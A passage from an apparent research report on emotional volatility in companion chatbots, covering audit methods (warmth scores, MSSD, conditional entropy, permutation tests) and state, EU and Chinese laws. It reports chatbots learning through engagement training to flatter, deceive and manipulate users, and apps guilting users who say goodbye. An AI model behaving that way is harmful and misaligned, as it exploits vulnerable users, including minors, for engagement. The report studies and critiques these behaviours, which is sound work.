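Targeting also weakens the argument that churn would stop a company from selecting volatility. Suppose that 2% of users respond to a volatile chatbot by chatting for 28 minutes a day without becoming more likely to leave. Each of them would chat for 3,920 minutes before leaving, instead of 2,800. If the chatbot were volatile only with them, the average across all users would rise from 2,800 to about 2,822, so optimizing for lifetime minutes would favor volatility. A rise of less than 1% would give the company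 little reason to investigate.

But this experiment didn't produce volatility either. The chatbot learned to agree, deceive and manipulate in training conversations of only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten, the training became unstable and the chatbot was no more harmful than before. Williams and colleagues attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve. The simulated users also followed their instructions, so the experiment shows which behaviors a chatbot can learn if some people reward them, but not how many real people would reward a chatbot for turning cold.

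### Romantic messages and longer conversations

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analyzed 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from chatbot use. A language model sorted the messages into 28 categories. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, conversations continued more than twice as long, on average, as after other messages.

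Romantic messages may not be why the conversations were twice as long, since someone who sets aside an evening for a romantic chat will probably both write romantic messages and talk for a long time. The chatbots also tended to follow the user's lead. They were about seven times as likely as usual to express romantic interest in the three messages after the user had done so. All 19 people's logs showed signs of delusional thinking, so they are not typical users.

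If the link is causal, training a chatbot for session length would make it more romantic, but not necessarily more volatile. None of the 28 categories covers coldness or jealousy towards the user, so Moore and colleagues can't say whether conversations lasted longer after a quarrel or whether people came back the next day. Adding a category for hostile replies to the same analysis would be an easy first step.

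### Does engagement training make companions jealous?

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) states the worry most directly. It suggests that training for engagement could lead a companion to behave like an anxious, jealous partner who needs constant reassurance and reacts badly when the user spends time with other people. This is plausible, particularly for replies to goodbyes, but untested, and the paper presents its causal claims as speculative hypotheses for later research.

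The paper also lists other possible causes: the text that language models learn from contains many jealous lovers, designers may want a companion to seem believably human, and users may choose insecure or controlling characters. It illustrates jealousy with Bing's conversation with Kevin Roose, a poor example of engagement training because Bing was a search tool.

A bigger difficulty is that Knox and colleagues also blame engagement training for flattery. A companion that agrees with everything behaves quite differently from one that sulks when you see your friends, so the hypothesis needs to specify when training would produce each. The answer probably depends partly on how long a period the objective covers and whether the company measures users' replies or their approval. Training on approval of single replies should produce flattery, and training on whether users answer could add clinging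 at goodbyes. Cycles of coldness and affection that look deliberate would require an objective covering a longer period and users who respond to the cycle.

Commercial apps' manipulative replies to goodbyes fit the hypothesis, but written instructions or romance novels in the training text could produce the same replies. To separate these causes, researchers could train two copies of one chatbot with identical personas, one on ratings of single replies and the other on whether people were still using it after two months. If the second copy's warmth became more variable than the first's, the training objective would be the likely cause. Simulated users would make the experiment cheaper but nearly circular, because the chatbot would learn volatility only if the researchers had built users who rewarded it.

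Some companies could get a partial answer from data they already have. Slingshot randomly assigned thousands of people to either a version of Ash trained partly for retention or its predecessor. It could compare how much each version's warmth varied from one reply to the next. Meta could do the same across its 15 versions, using the same characters and opening messages for each.

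## How to detect volatility in a chatbot

To compare the volatility of two versions of a chatbot, an auditor would collect conversations, score each reply for warmth, and check the scores against human ratings. The auditor would then calculate how far and how unpredictably the scores move, and test what the swings depend on. Researchers have methods for each step, but nobody seems to have published an audit that applies all of them to a companion chatbot.

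### Collecting conversations

The auditor needs long, dated records of the same companion talking to the same user, because short ones easily miss rare cold replies. If one reply in 20 is cold, the auditor needs about 60 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If one in 100 is cold, the auditor needs about 300. Working out whether the cold replies follow a pattern takes many more.

The audit that Wei, Zhang and Tyson report in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* is very large but unsuited to detecting volatility. They put 5,000 questions to popular characters on each of 16 platforms, and the same 5,000 to randomly chosen characters. They judged 65.1% of the answers unsafe, compared with 17.7% for ordinary language models. They started a new chat for every question so that earlier exchanges couldn't affect the answer. This makes platforms easier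 to compare, but it also removes the history in which a quarrel could develop.

In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) had a language model play nine vulnerable users on paid Replika accounts in boyfriend or girlfriend mode. Each account began with getting-to-know-you conversations to build up some history, because companion apps often treat new accounts differently. The simulated users then raised difficult subjects, such as self-harm or infidelity, for up to 15 turns each.

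Auditors should also note the app's version and any replies the user edited or regenerated. Running several accounts in parallel helps identify changes caused by updates, since these should affect all the accounts at about the same time.

### Scoring each reply for warmth

One automatic score, SocioT Warmth, relies on the fact that friends and strangers talk differently. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) introduced it in *HumT DumT*. Their software uses GPT-2, an old and small language model, to estimate how likely a piece of text is after phrases such as "The friend said" and after phrases such as "The stranger said". The score is

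warmth = log (probability after warm speakers ÷ probability after cold speakers)

A positive score means the text sounds more like a friend, lover, mentor or idol than a stranger, enemy, examiner or dictator. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) used the score in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* to confirm that five models became warmer during training. A change in average warmth is easier to detect than volatility, because errors on single replies mostly cancel out in an average.

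SocioT has some weaknesses for studying companion chatbots. It measures how intimate the language is, and jealous lovers use intimate language too. Theo's "You obviously don't need me" might well score as warm, since strangers rarely say it. The software also reads only the first 300 characters, so it would miss an insult at the end of a long reply.

A language model can also rate a reply's warmth after reading it with the user's message. *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues, 2026) tested an OpenAI voice model with 38 scripts in which a user gradually reveals a problem over seven messages. The model received each script twice, once for spoken replies and once for text, and GPT-4o rated the warmth of all 532 replies from 0 to 3. Warmth rose gradually over the conversation. The user's messages were the same in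 both conditions, so the chatbot's replies couldn't change them, but the scripts did become more emotional as they went on.

To detect volatility, the rater would need a scale that includes hostility, such as −5 to +5, with written examples of each level. On a scale from 0 to 3, an insult and a flat factual answer could both get 0. Speech also needs separate treatment, because a transcript would not show changes in the voice. The voice model spoke faster, more quietly and at a lower pitch at the end of the scripts than at the start.

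Emotion classifiers offer a third approach. Juneja and Lomidze used one to label each of Replika's 1,674 replies with the most probable of 28 emotions. Curiosity accounted for 39.8% of replies and caring for 20.7%, while anger, annoyance and disgust each accounted for less than 1%. This is decent evidence that Replika is now rarely hostile, even to troubled users. But a single label can't capture a mix of emotions. A classifier could label "I love you, so why do you keep leaving me?" as love, although it is also a reproach.

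### Checking the scores against people

People don't agree very well about warmth, which limits how accurate any automatic score can be. Four annotators who checked SocioT agreed only moderately on whether texts were warm or cold (a kappa above 0.4, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). They agreed better on how socially close the speaker sounded (above 0.6). Two listeners who rated 30 of Kim and colleagues' audio clips agreed very poorly on the exact ratings (0.13 on a similar measure), but their ratings put the conversations in roughly the same order as GPT-4o's (a correlation of 0.50).

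Specific behaviours are easier to recognise than overall warmth. In the goodbye audit by De Freitas and colleagues, the two raters' agreement was at least 0.91 for every app. An auditor could therefore rate overall warmth and record whether each reply contains an insult, a threat to leave or an attempt to make the user feel guilty.

The sample used to check the scorer against human ratings needs many hostile replies. If only 2% of replies are hostile, a scorer that calls every reply friendly will agree with people 98% of the time while detecting no hostility.

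Random scoring errors also make a steady chatbot look volatile. Suppose a chatbot's true warmth is always 3, but each score is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The scores will have a variance of about 1 even though the chatbot never changed. Auditors can estimate this false volatility by scoring a chatbot they know to be steady.

### Measuring the size and speed of swings

Psychologists face the same statistical problem when they study unstable moods. They ask people several times a day how they feel, then summarise each person's ratings. Pirla, Taquet and Quoidbach (2022) list the usual measures in *Measuring affect dynamics*. For n replies with warmth scores x₁ to xₙ:

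- **Mean:** M = Σxᵢ / n. This is the average warmth.
- **Variance:** Σ(xᵢ − M)² / n. This shows how far the replies are from the average, in any order. Its square root is the standard deviation.
- **Mean squared successive difference (MSSD):** Σ(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)² / (n − 1). This shows how much warmth changes from one reply to the next.
- **Autocorrelation:** Σ(xᵢ − M)(xᵢ₊₁ − M) / Σ(xᵢ − M)². This is positive if a warm reply tends to follow a warm one, and negative if a cold reply tends to follow a warm one.

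Two companions can have the same mean and variance in warmth but different MSSDs. Suppose one has a single long cold spell, scoring 3, 3, 3, 3, −1, −1, −1, −1, and the other alternates, scoring 3, −1, 3, −1, 3, −1, 3, −1. Both have a mean of 1, and every reply is 2 points from that mean, so both have a variance of 4. The first companion's warmth changes only once, by 4 points, so its MSSD is 16 ÷ 7, or about 2.3. The second's changes by 4 points all seven times, so its MSSD is 16.

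If the replies in a long conversation were independent, the MSSD would be about twice the variance, or 8 in this case. A much lower value means the companion's tone tends to persist from one reply to the next, and a much higher one means it tends to reverse.

The average matters because it limits how much warmth can vary. On a scale from −5 to +5, a companion with an average of 0 can have a standard deviation of up to 5, but one with an average of +4 can't exceed 3. Pirla and colleagues include a measure that divides the standard deviation by this maximum. Adjusting for the average can matter in people too. *Affect fluctuations examined with ecological momentary assessment* followed 365 people for two weeks and found the largest swings in those with current depression or anxiety. After the researchers controlled for average mood, the difference between current and recovered patients was no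 longer statistically significant.

Combining these measures into a single volatility score would be a mistake. A systematic review, *Statistical Conceptualisation of Mood Instability*, found that psychiatric researchers define mood instability inconsistently and often confuse it with related ideas. A company could exploit similar confusion about chatbot volatility by reporting whichever measure made its chatbot look steadiest.

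### Measuring unpredictability

The alternating companion has a very high MSSD but is completely predictable, because a cold reply always follows a warm one. Research on variable schedules concerns rewards that people can't predict, so an auditor also needs a measure of unpredictability.

Conditional entropy measures how uncertain the next reply is once you know the last one. The auditor sorts the replies into categories, such as warm and cold, and counts how often each category follows each other one. The formula is

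H = −Σᵢ πᵢ Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log₂ Pᵢⱼ

where πᵢ is the share of the time spent in category i and Pᵢⱼ is the chance that category j comes next. With two categories, H is 0 bits if the next reply is certain and 1 bit if it is as uncertain as a coin toss.

For the companion with one cold spell, three of the four replies that followed a warm reply were also warm. The uncertainty of a 3-to-1 split is 0.81 bits. The reply after a cold one was always cold, so its uncertainty is zero. Four of the seven transitions started from a warm reply, so H is 4/7 × 0.81, or 0.46 bits.

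Two more sequences with the same mean and variance show what entropy adds:

| Pattern | Warmth of eight replies | MSSD | Autocorrelation | Conditional entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One cold spell | 3, 3, 3, 3, −1, −1, −1, −1 | 2.3 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Alternating | 3, −1, 3, −1, 3, −1, 3, −1 | 16 | −0.88 | 0 |
| Irregular | 3, 3, −1, 3, −1, −1, −1, 3 | 9.1 | −0.13 | 0.97 |
| Repeating pairs | 3, 3, −1, −1, 3, 3, −1, −1 | 6.9 | 0.13 | 0.97 |

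Entropy clearly separates the alternating companion from the irregular one. Autocorrelation does too, but only because the alternation is simple. The companion with repeating pairs has an autocorrelation close to zero and the same entropy as the irregular companion, so neither measure detects its pattern. Yet a user who remembers the last two replies can predict it just as well as the alternating companion. If the auditor conditions on the last two replies instead of one, the entropy of the repeating pairs falls to 0.

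Looking further back requires much more data. With five categories of warmth, there are 25 possible pairs of previous replies, so 500 replies give only about 20 examples of each pair. In a short record, most pairs appear once or twice, which makes almost any companion look predictable. Even the irregular sequence's conditional entropy drops to 0.67 bits when the auditor conditions on two replies.

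*Estimating the Entropy Rate of Finite Markov Chains* (Vegetabile, Molet and colleagues, 2017) compares ways of estimating entropy from short records of behaviour. One method borrows from file compression. Predictable sequences contain many repeated stretches, so software can compress them more. With this method, the auditor doesn't have to decide how far back to look, but the estimates are biased for short sequences. All the methods assume that the underlying pattern stays the same, so an auditor should analyse the periods before and after an update separately.

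Research on parents suggests that this kind of unpredictability can matter separately from the average quality of care. Davis, McCormack and colleagues (2022), in *Early life exposure to unpredictable parental sensory signals shapes cognitive development*, recorded when mothers spoke to their babies, touched them or showed them toys during ten minutes of play. Among 71 children, those whose mothers had higher entropy made more errors on a memory test at age six and a half (a correlation of about 0.32), and the link remained after the researchers controlled for the mothers' sensitivity. However, the study's test did not measure attachment. The mothers' entropy in the first half of a session correlated only 0.5 with their entropy in the second half, so ten minutes gives a rough estimate.

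Entropy does not measure the size of the swings. A companion that varied at random between +3 and +2 could score close to 1 bit, although few users would notice the difference. The auditor therefore needs to report entropy alongside the variance and MSSD.

### Testing what the swings depend on

A companion chatbot's warmth scores can look erratic even when its user can predict them. Suppose a chatbot called Theo is cold in a quarter of its replies, spread irregularly through the conversation. Without other information, the uncertainty about whether a given reply will be cold is 0.81 bits. If Theo is cold exactly when its user, Dana, mentions friends, the uncertainty falls to zero once the auditor takes Dana's messages into account. A large fall like this means that the warmth is contingent on what the user says.

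The most important events to test are goodbyes, absences, mentions of other people and refusals to pay. For each one, the auditor compares the warmth of the next reply with that of another reply from the same companion to the same user, at a similar point in the conversation and after a similar level of warmth. Matching on previous warmth matters because an app might offer a subscription at a particularly romantic moment. If the last reply scored +5, the next one will probably score lower whether or not the user pays.

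A permutation test shows whether the difference could easily be due to chance. Suppose an auditor has eight goodbyes from separate conversations, each matched with an ordinary moment. The replies to the goodbyes differ from their matches by −5, −4, −4, −3, −2, −2, −1 and +1 points, an average fall of 2.5. If goodbyes made no difference, either reply in each pair could equally well carry the label "goodbye". The auditor can therefore try all 2⁸, or 256, ways of assigning the labels. Only three produce an average fall of at least 2.5 points, and another three produce a rise that large. The probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance is therefore 6 ÷ 256, or 2.3%.

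That would pass the usual 5% threshold if the auditor tested only goodbyes. With four tests, a cautious auditor would divide the threshold by four, to 1.25%, and need more goodbyes. The auditor also shouldn't shuffle neighbouring replies as if they were independent, because if moods last for 20 messages, 20 cold replies may amount to only one cold spell.

The test works better with simulated users. The auditor can run many copies of the same conversation and randomly choose whether the next message in each is a goodbye or a remark of similar length and tone, which removes the need to search for matches. Testing absences takes longer because some accounts have to stay silent for a day or a week while others keep chatting.

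The auditor could use the same method to test how warmth returns. During a cold spell, some simulated users would apologise, some would change the subject and some would wait. The results would show whether warmth returned after a certain number of messages, as on a ratio schedule, or after a certain time, as on an interval schedule.

### Mirroring and requested role-play

Some of a chatbot's mood swings copy the user's. Chu and colleagues, whose Reddit screenshots showed chatbots matching their users' moods, used a permutation test and found that the emotions of users and chatbots moved together much more closely in real conversations than in randomly mismatched ones. Users led in strongly expressing seven of the eight emotions, so the chatbot usually followed the user's mood in these short excerpts.

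An auditor can estimate how much a chatbot's warmth normally changes with the user's mood and subtract that from the observed change. Suppose a companion's warmth usually falls by a third of a point for each point that the user's mood falls. When a user goes from +3 to −3, the reply would normally be about 2 points colder. If it is 6 points colder, mirroring the user's mood doesn't explain the other 4. The auditor should calculate the volatility measures with and without this adjustment, because an insult can still hurt a user even if it mirrors their mood.

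The adjustment can remove too much, since the chatbot's tone also affects the user's mood. If Theo's coldness upset Dana and the next reply was cold too, a simple calculation would attribute that reply to Dana's mood. Fixed scripts such as Kim and colleagues' avoid this problem, but they don't adapt to the chatbot's replies, so the conversation may stop making sense.

Role-play is harder to deal with. For *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 155 chat histories donated by Character.AI and Replika users. After reading them, they removed 41 that consisted only of role-play. This suited their study of users' real feelings, but in an audit of volatility it would discard both chats in which the user had asked for a bully and chats in which a gentle character turned cruel mid-story.

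It would be better to keep role-play conversations in the data and record whether the user asked for the cruelty, whether the character's description mentioned it, and whether the cruelty stopped when the user objected. Outsiders usually can't check the character's full instructions. Wei and colleagues found that most characters and platforms don't reveal them.

### Simulated users, donated chats and company records

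Simulated users give an auditor the most control, but if one gradually becomes gloomier, a chatbot that mirrors moods will too, and the auditor may blame the chatbot. *SPASM* (2026) checks for such drift by repeatedly asking a simulated person the same questions about themselves and measuring how far the answers move from the originals. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) found that repeating the full persona instructions during the conversation reduced drift. It also warns that a simulated user can be stable but still unrealistic or stereotyped. An auditor can use simulated users to test how a companion reacts to an apology, but not to find out whether real people would apologise.

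Donated chats show what real users experienced, although people may leave out the worst or most embarrassing parts. Donated chats also tend to be too short to show how a companion behaves after a day's absence. In Nguyen and colleagues' dataset, only 63 of the 130 donors supplied usable times and dates. Their histories covered 92 days on average, but the median was 0.1 days, or less than two and a half hours.

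Companies are best placed to find out whether cold spells lead to more return visits, because they have complete records and know who came back. Comparing users who had cold spells with users who didn't would be misleading, because heavy users are more likely both to encounter a cold spell and to return. But a language model's wording is partly random, so whether a user gets a cold reply depends partly on chance, which creates something close to an experiment.

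For example, the company could take a saved conversation and generate 20 possible replies at the same point. If four are cold, the user had roughly a 20% chance of getting a cold one. Among users who faced the same chance, the company could then compare how many of those who got a cold reply returned within a week with how many of those who didn't. It must include people who never came back, or the cold replies will seem less harmful than they were.

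The effect of one reply would probably be small. If half of users normally return within a week, detecting a rise to 51% would take about 39,000 people in each group. Most researchers could not run a study that large, but a company with a large app easily could. No company seems to have published such an analysis.

### How well the existing tools work

*When Chatbots Accommodate*, by Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), audits about 47,000 messages from real conversations with Replika, Character.AI and a plain GPT-4.1 chatbot. The messages come from *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), in which 110 people used these chatbots weekly for four weeks. The audit sorts users' messages into five types, such as distress or asking for help, and chatbots' replies into seven, such as caring, advice or a follow-up question.

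The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning, in which software looks for a set of rewards that would make the chatbot's actual replies look like sensible choices. The software uses these rewards to estimate the probability of each type of reply to each type of message. This describes how the chatbot behaves, but the researchers stress that it doesn't reveal what the company trained it to do.

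Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 became less likely to ask follow-up questions when users described inner distress. The probability fell by about 8 percentage points a week, while replies that set limits or referred the user elsewhere became more common. A user might well experience this as growing coldness, but the change was steady and in one direction, with no sign of the warmth returning.

The labels were reasonably accurate overall. Gemini, the model that assigned them, agreed with the two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other (kappas of 0.70 and 0.59 with the annotators, and 0.66 between them), but it found only about a third of the pushback, limits and referrals. None of the seven categories covers jealousy or hostility, so the audit could miss the replies that matter most for volatility.

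The researchers could, however, predict a chatbot's reply better when they knew the type of its previous reply as well as the user's latest message. This is encouraging because it suggests that a chatbot's replies depend partly on its earlier ones, and measures such as autocorrelation would detect that dependence.

Nguyen and colleagues' detectors search users' messages, rather than the chatbot's, for 14 signs of emotional overreliance, such as treating the chatbot's judgment as authoritative or being upset by its apparent indifference. At least one sign appeared in 63.2% of the 114 remaining chat histories, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. For 12 of the 14 signs, at least one version of the detector met the researchers' standard for accuracy.

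Those results would look much worse in ordinary use, because the researchers tested the detectors on sets in which one message in five showed the behaviour. Emotional deference, one of the more common signs, appeared in only 87 of 12,726 user messages, or about 0.7%. Suppose a detector catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of other messages. 80% of the messages it flags in the test sets would be true cases, compared with only about 10% at the natural rate.

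No detector could find two of the 14 signs: users saying they don't need to talk to other people, and compulsively returning to the chatbot. Compulsive return is the sign closest to the persistence that variable schedules produce, but human annotators found only one example of it. Records of when people open the app would be a better way to find it than the words they type.

Benchmarks for companion chatbots mostly test whether a chatbot behaves well in one reply or one conversation. *INTIMA* uses 368 prompts to check whether each reply encourages companionship or maintains boundaries. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 chatbots in 20-turn conversations with simulated users who open up when they feel heard and withdraw when the chatbot judges, lectures or rushes them. The researchers chose not to score warmth, which they regard as a matter of style. The judges consider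 whether a chatbot's tone is consistent, but only as one item on a checklist for a broader score.

Research on long conversations is more advanced for coding assistants than for companion chatbots. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured changes in persona over 57 coding sessions. Some models drifted almost immediately, others drifted after tens of steps, and one barely changed. When the software condensed the earlier conversation into a summary, the drift stayed about the same. If companion chatbots behave similarly, summarising a long quarrel might not end it.

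| Tool | What it measures | Does it show change over time? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *When Chatbots Accommodate* | Types of reply to vulnerable users | Yes, over four weeks, but only for GPT-4.1 |
| Kim and colleagues | Warmth of each reply | Yes, over seven messages |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Signs of overreliance in users' messages | It could, but few dated histories are long enough |
| Liu and colleagues | Quality of support and how far users open up | Openness, over 20 turns |
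| *INTIMA* | Companionship and boundaries in single replies | No |
| *ContextEcho* | Persona drift in coding sessions | Yes, but not for companions |

*Best friends, not forever*, a newer evaluation cited in *RealCompanion* (2026), is about long-term persona collapse and drift in AI companions. That is closer to the subject, but drift is different from volatility. A companion that slowly became colder over six months would have drifted a long way but would have a very low MSSD.

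Before relying on any of these tools, an auditor could test the whole procedure on a chatbot with a known pattern. With Kirk and colleagues' dial, the auditor could hold a model's relationship-seeking constant, alternate it or shuffle it from one conversation to the next. If the measures don't distinguish these three versions, the auditor can't use them to determine whether a commercial companion is volatile.

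## Laws against unpredictable rewards in companion chatbots

In 2025 California's legislature considered a bill, SB 243, that would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their companion chatbots from rewarding users "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". These phrases describe variable-interval and variable-ratio schedules, respectively.

The clause covered adults as well as children, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis written for an April hearing. Anyone injured by a violation could have sued for at least $1,000. The sentence containing the clause would also have required companies to stop companions from encouraging more engagement. That requirement didn't depend on unpredictability and might have covered a friendly "talk to you tomorrow".

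The clause was still in the bill at its July 8, 2025 hearing, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025). The committee's staff read it as covering both rewards and "emotional cues", such as unsolicited messages like "I miss you". The legislature removed the clause before passing the bill in September. The final law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind known minors to take breaks, but doesn't restrict rewards.

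Nobody involved seems to have publicly explained why the clause was removed. Lobbying is a plausible reason. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, reports that tech groups lobbied aggressively on SB 243 and a stricter bill, AB 1064, and that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064. TechNet, a trade group, later wrote in a letter that legislators had dropped SB 243's audit requirement after hearing from industry, but it didn't mention the reward clause.

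### Oregon, Washington and Colorado

Three other states passed laws in 2026 that restrict how chatbots keep minors engaged. All three take effect on January 1, 2027, so no court has interpreted them yet.

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) comes closest to the clause California dropped. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from giving minors "a system of rewards or affirmations", whether "on a variable schedule or otherwise", if the purpose is to reinforce behaviour or maximise the time minors spend with it. When a minor wants to end a conversation, use the companion less or delete an account, the companion must not respond with unsolicited messages of "simulated emotional distress, loneliness or abandonment", or otherwise try to arouse guilt or sympathy.

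The second clause is easier to apply, and it covers some of the replies that De Freitas and colleagues recorded when they said goodbye to commercial apps. "Please don't leave, I need you!" would clearly violate it. But "before you go, I want to say one more thing" probably wouldn't, because it appeals to curiosity. That reply kept people in the chat longest.

Washington's governor signed HB 2225 on March 24 (Hunton, *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, 2026). The law's main rule on engagement requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause the chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship" with the user (Mayer Brown, 2026). The law's examples include excessive praise, prompts to return for emotional support, discouraging breaks and promoting isolation from family (Future of Privacy Forum, *The Rest of the West*).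 None of these depends on whether the chatbot's behaviour is predictable.

As introduced, Colorado's *HB26-1263* barred companies from giving minors "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals" with the intent of increasing engagement. The official summary of the final act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), describes a ban on points or rewards to encourage engagement but does not mention intervals. The summary may omit that condition. If the final act dropped it, the ban is broader and covers a fixed daily bonus as well as a random prize.

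| Law | Whom the engagement rules protect | What they restrict | Does purpose matter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, early SB 243 | Everyone | Unpredictable rewards, and encouraging more use | No |
| California, enacted SB 243 | Nobody | Nothing | – |
| Oregon | Users the company knows or has reason to believe are minors | Rewards and affirmations on any schedule, and distressed replies to users who want to leave | Yes, for rewards and affirmations |
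| Washington | Known minors, and users of products directed to children | Techniques that prolong an emotional relationship | For some examples, such as excessive praise |
| Colorado | Known minors | Points or rewards, and statements that simulate emotional dependence | Yes, for points and rewards |

### Whether affection counts as a reward

Psychologists count a warm reply as a reward if it makes the user more likely to write again, but a court would probably pay more attention to the words around "reward" in the law. Colorado's law mentions rewards alongside points, which suggests badges, streaks and prizes. The Colorado House Democrats described the aim as preventing "the gamification of chatbots". The outfits that Ani's users unlock by maintaining streaks would clearly be rewards in this sense, but Ani's declarations of love probably wouldn't.

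Oregon's word "affirmations" fits affection much better, since "I'm so proud of you" is an affirmation in the ordinary sense. But one compliment isn't a "system", so a plaintiff would need to show a pattern across many replies.

The words "or otherwise" also make the timing of rewards legally irrelevant. A companion that praises every message to keep a teenager chatting violates the clause, as does one that praises messages at random. Oregon's law therefore gives companies no particular reason to prefer steady warmth to intermittent warmth, and their safest response may be to make companions less affectionate with minors.

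A ban on rewards is harder to apply to withdrawn affection, because a companion that goes cold isn't giving the user anything. A plaintiff could argue that the coldness and the later warmth form one system, in which the companion withholds affection so that its return rewards an apology. That argument makes psychological sense, but Oregon's reward clause doesn't mention withdrawing affection.

### Purpose and effect

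Oregon's purpose test would be easiest to meet if a company had written down its aim. For example, if its staff compared two versions of a companion, saw that teenagers spent longer with the moodier one, and released it for that reason, the report on that comparison would be strong evidence. Instructions telling a character to be jealous would be weaker evidence, because the company could say it wanted a believable character.

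The clause is harder to apply to accidental volatility. If a company trained a chatbot to maximise chat time and it became volatile as a result, the company intended to increase engagement but may not have intended to set up a system of rewards. A court could treat the training objective as the purpose, or require evidence that someone knew about the volatility. Volatility caused by chance, a filter or an update would almost certainly fall outside the clause.

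A law based on effects avoids the question of what the company intended, but someone has to prove the effect. Washington's general rule refers to what a technique causes, although some of its examples concern purpose, such as praise or messages designed to prolong use. To show that a chatbot's cold spells prolonged a relationship, a plaintiff would need the company's logs and a fair comparison with similar users whose chatbots had no cold spells. An expert witness couldn't cite a controlled trial showing that inconsistent warmth has this effect in general.

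Oregon and Washington require only reasonable measures. A company that regularly tested its companion chatbot for volatility and fixed the problems it found would have a good defence even if some replies were still cold.

### California's newer bills

California's legislators took up the subject again in 2026 with two matching bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023. The July version of SB 1119, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), would limit children to one hour per conversation and two hours per day. It would also require measures to stop companion chatbots from discouraging breaks, suggesting that a child needs to return frequently, or being "excessively sycophantic". Companies would face annual independent audits and penalties of up to $15,000 per child for each intentional violation.

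The bill defines sycophancy as validating a user's preferences or desires with the "primary purpose or effect" of optimising engagement. This wording would let prosecutors act without proving intent, but it covers only validation, so a companion's sulking would fall outside it. The July version also had no rule on variable rewards, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked legislators to add one.

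The Assembly passed SB 1119 on August 31 after two more rounds of amendments that month, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Newsom signed a set of child-safety bills on September 10 that included limits on chatbot sessions. Both bills contained such limits, so at least one has very probably become law, though the final wording may differ from the July text.

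### Congress, the EU and China

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, reviewed several chatbot bills that were before Congress in August 2026. The GUARD Act would ban minors from using AI companions, while the CHATBOT Act would let parents switch off rewards and notifications. The House had passed a broader package, the KIDS Act, in June.

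The U.S. Senate's *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act 2.0*, introduced in July, would require reasonable measures against "creating emotional dependency". It doesn't mention reward schedules, but it would stop chatbots made for companionship from remembering earlier conversations with minors. That would make it hard for a chatbot to be hostile to a minor because of something said in an earlier conversation.

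The EU's AI Act prohibits some manipulative systems, including ones that exploit people's age, if their objective or effect is to materially distort behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's guidance gives the example of a game that uses AI to create unpredictable rewards for children. A companion chatbot that switches unpredictably between warmth and hostility could fall under the same ban, but the requirement of significant harm is hard to meet.

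China's internet regulator proposed rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft would forbid companion chatbots from obstructing users who want to leave, and forbid providers from making dependence or psychological control a design goal. Like Oregon's law, it covers attempts to keep users from leaving more directly than swings in warmth.

### A companion that turns cold after a missed day

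Suppose Dana is 15 and the company behind Theo knows it. Dana usually chats every day but misses Tuesday. On Wednesday Theo answers Dana's greeting with "Oh, you're back", stays curt for several messages, and becomes affectionate again when Dana promises to write tomorrow. The same thing happens after most absences, but the number of curt messages varies.

ITIF gives almost the same example, a companion that becomes "emotionally distant" when a user fails to log in every day, and describes it as a negative use of virtual rewards. The laws would treat the case quite differently.

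- **California:** SB 243 as enacted wouldn't restrict Theo's behaviour. The early version might have, because warmth returned after an inconsistent number of messages, provided that a court counted warmth as a reward.
- **Oregon:** The clause on leaving probably wouldn't apply, since a day's silence doesn't clearly indicate a wish to cut down and Theo seems resentful rather than distressed. If Dana had written "I'm trying to use this less" and Theo had answered "So you're abandoning me", it would. The reward clause could cover Theo's renewed affection, but only with proof of a system and a purpose.
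- **Washington:** This is Dana's best chance of the enacted laws. Theo's coldness discourages breaks, and the affection that follows the promise encourages Dana to return for companionship.
- **Colorado:** The ban on points and rewards probably wouldn't apply unless Dana also lost a streak or a prize. A message such as "I can't cope when you're gone" could violate the separate rule on simulated emotional dependence.
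- **SB 1119, July version:** Theo's behaviour arguably suggests that Dana needs to return frequently, which the bill covers. By default, companies would also have to delete children's conversations within 48 hours, but Monday's chat could still exist on Wednesday morning.

If Dana were 30, none of the engagement rules in the three new state laws would apply, so adults lost the most when California dropped its clause against unpredictable rewards.

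*Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker kept by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, rates Washington's law as protecting minors from manipulative features, and Oregon's and Colorado's as protecting them only from extreme harms. That seems too harsh on Oregon, whose clause on leaving deals with a common manipulative feature, but the ratings fairly describe how the laws would handle Theo.

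### Objections and replies

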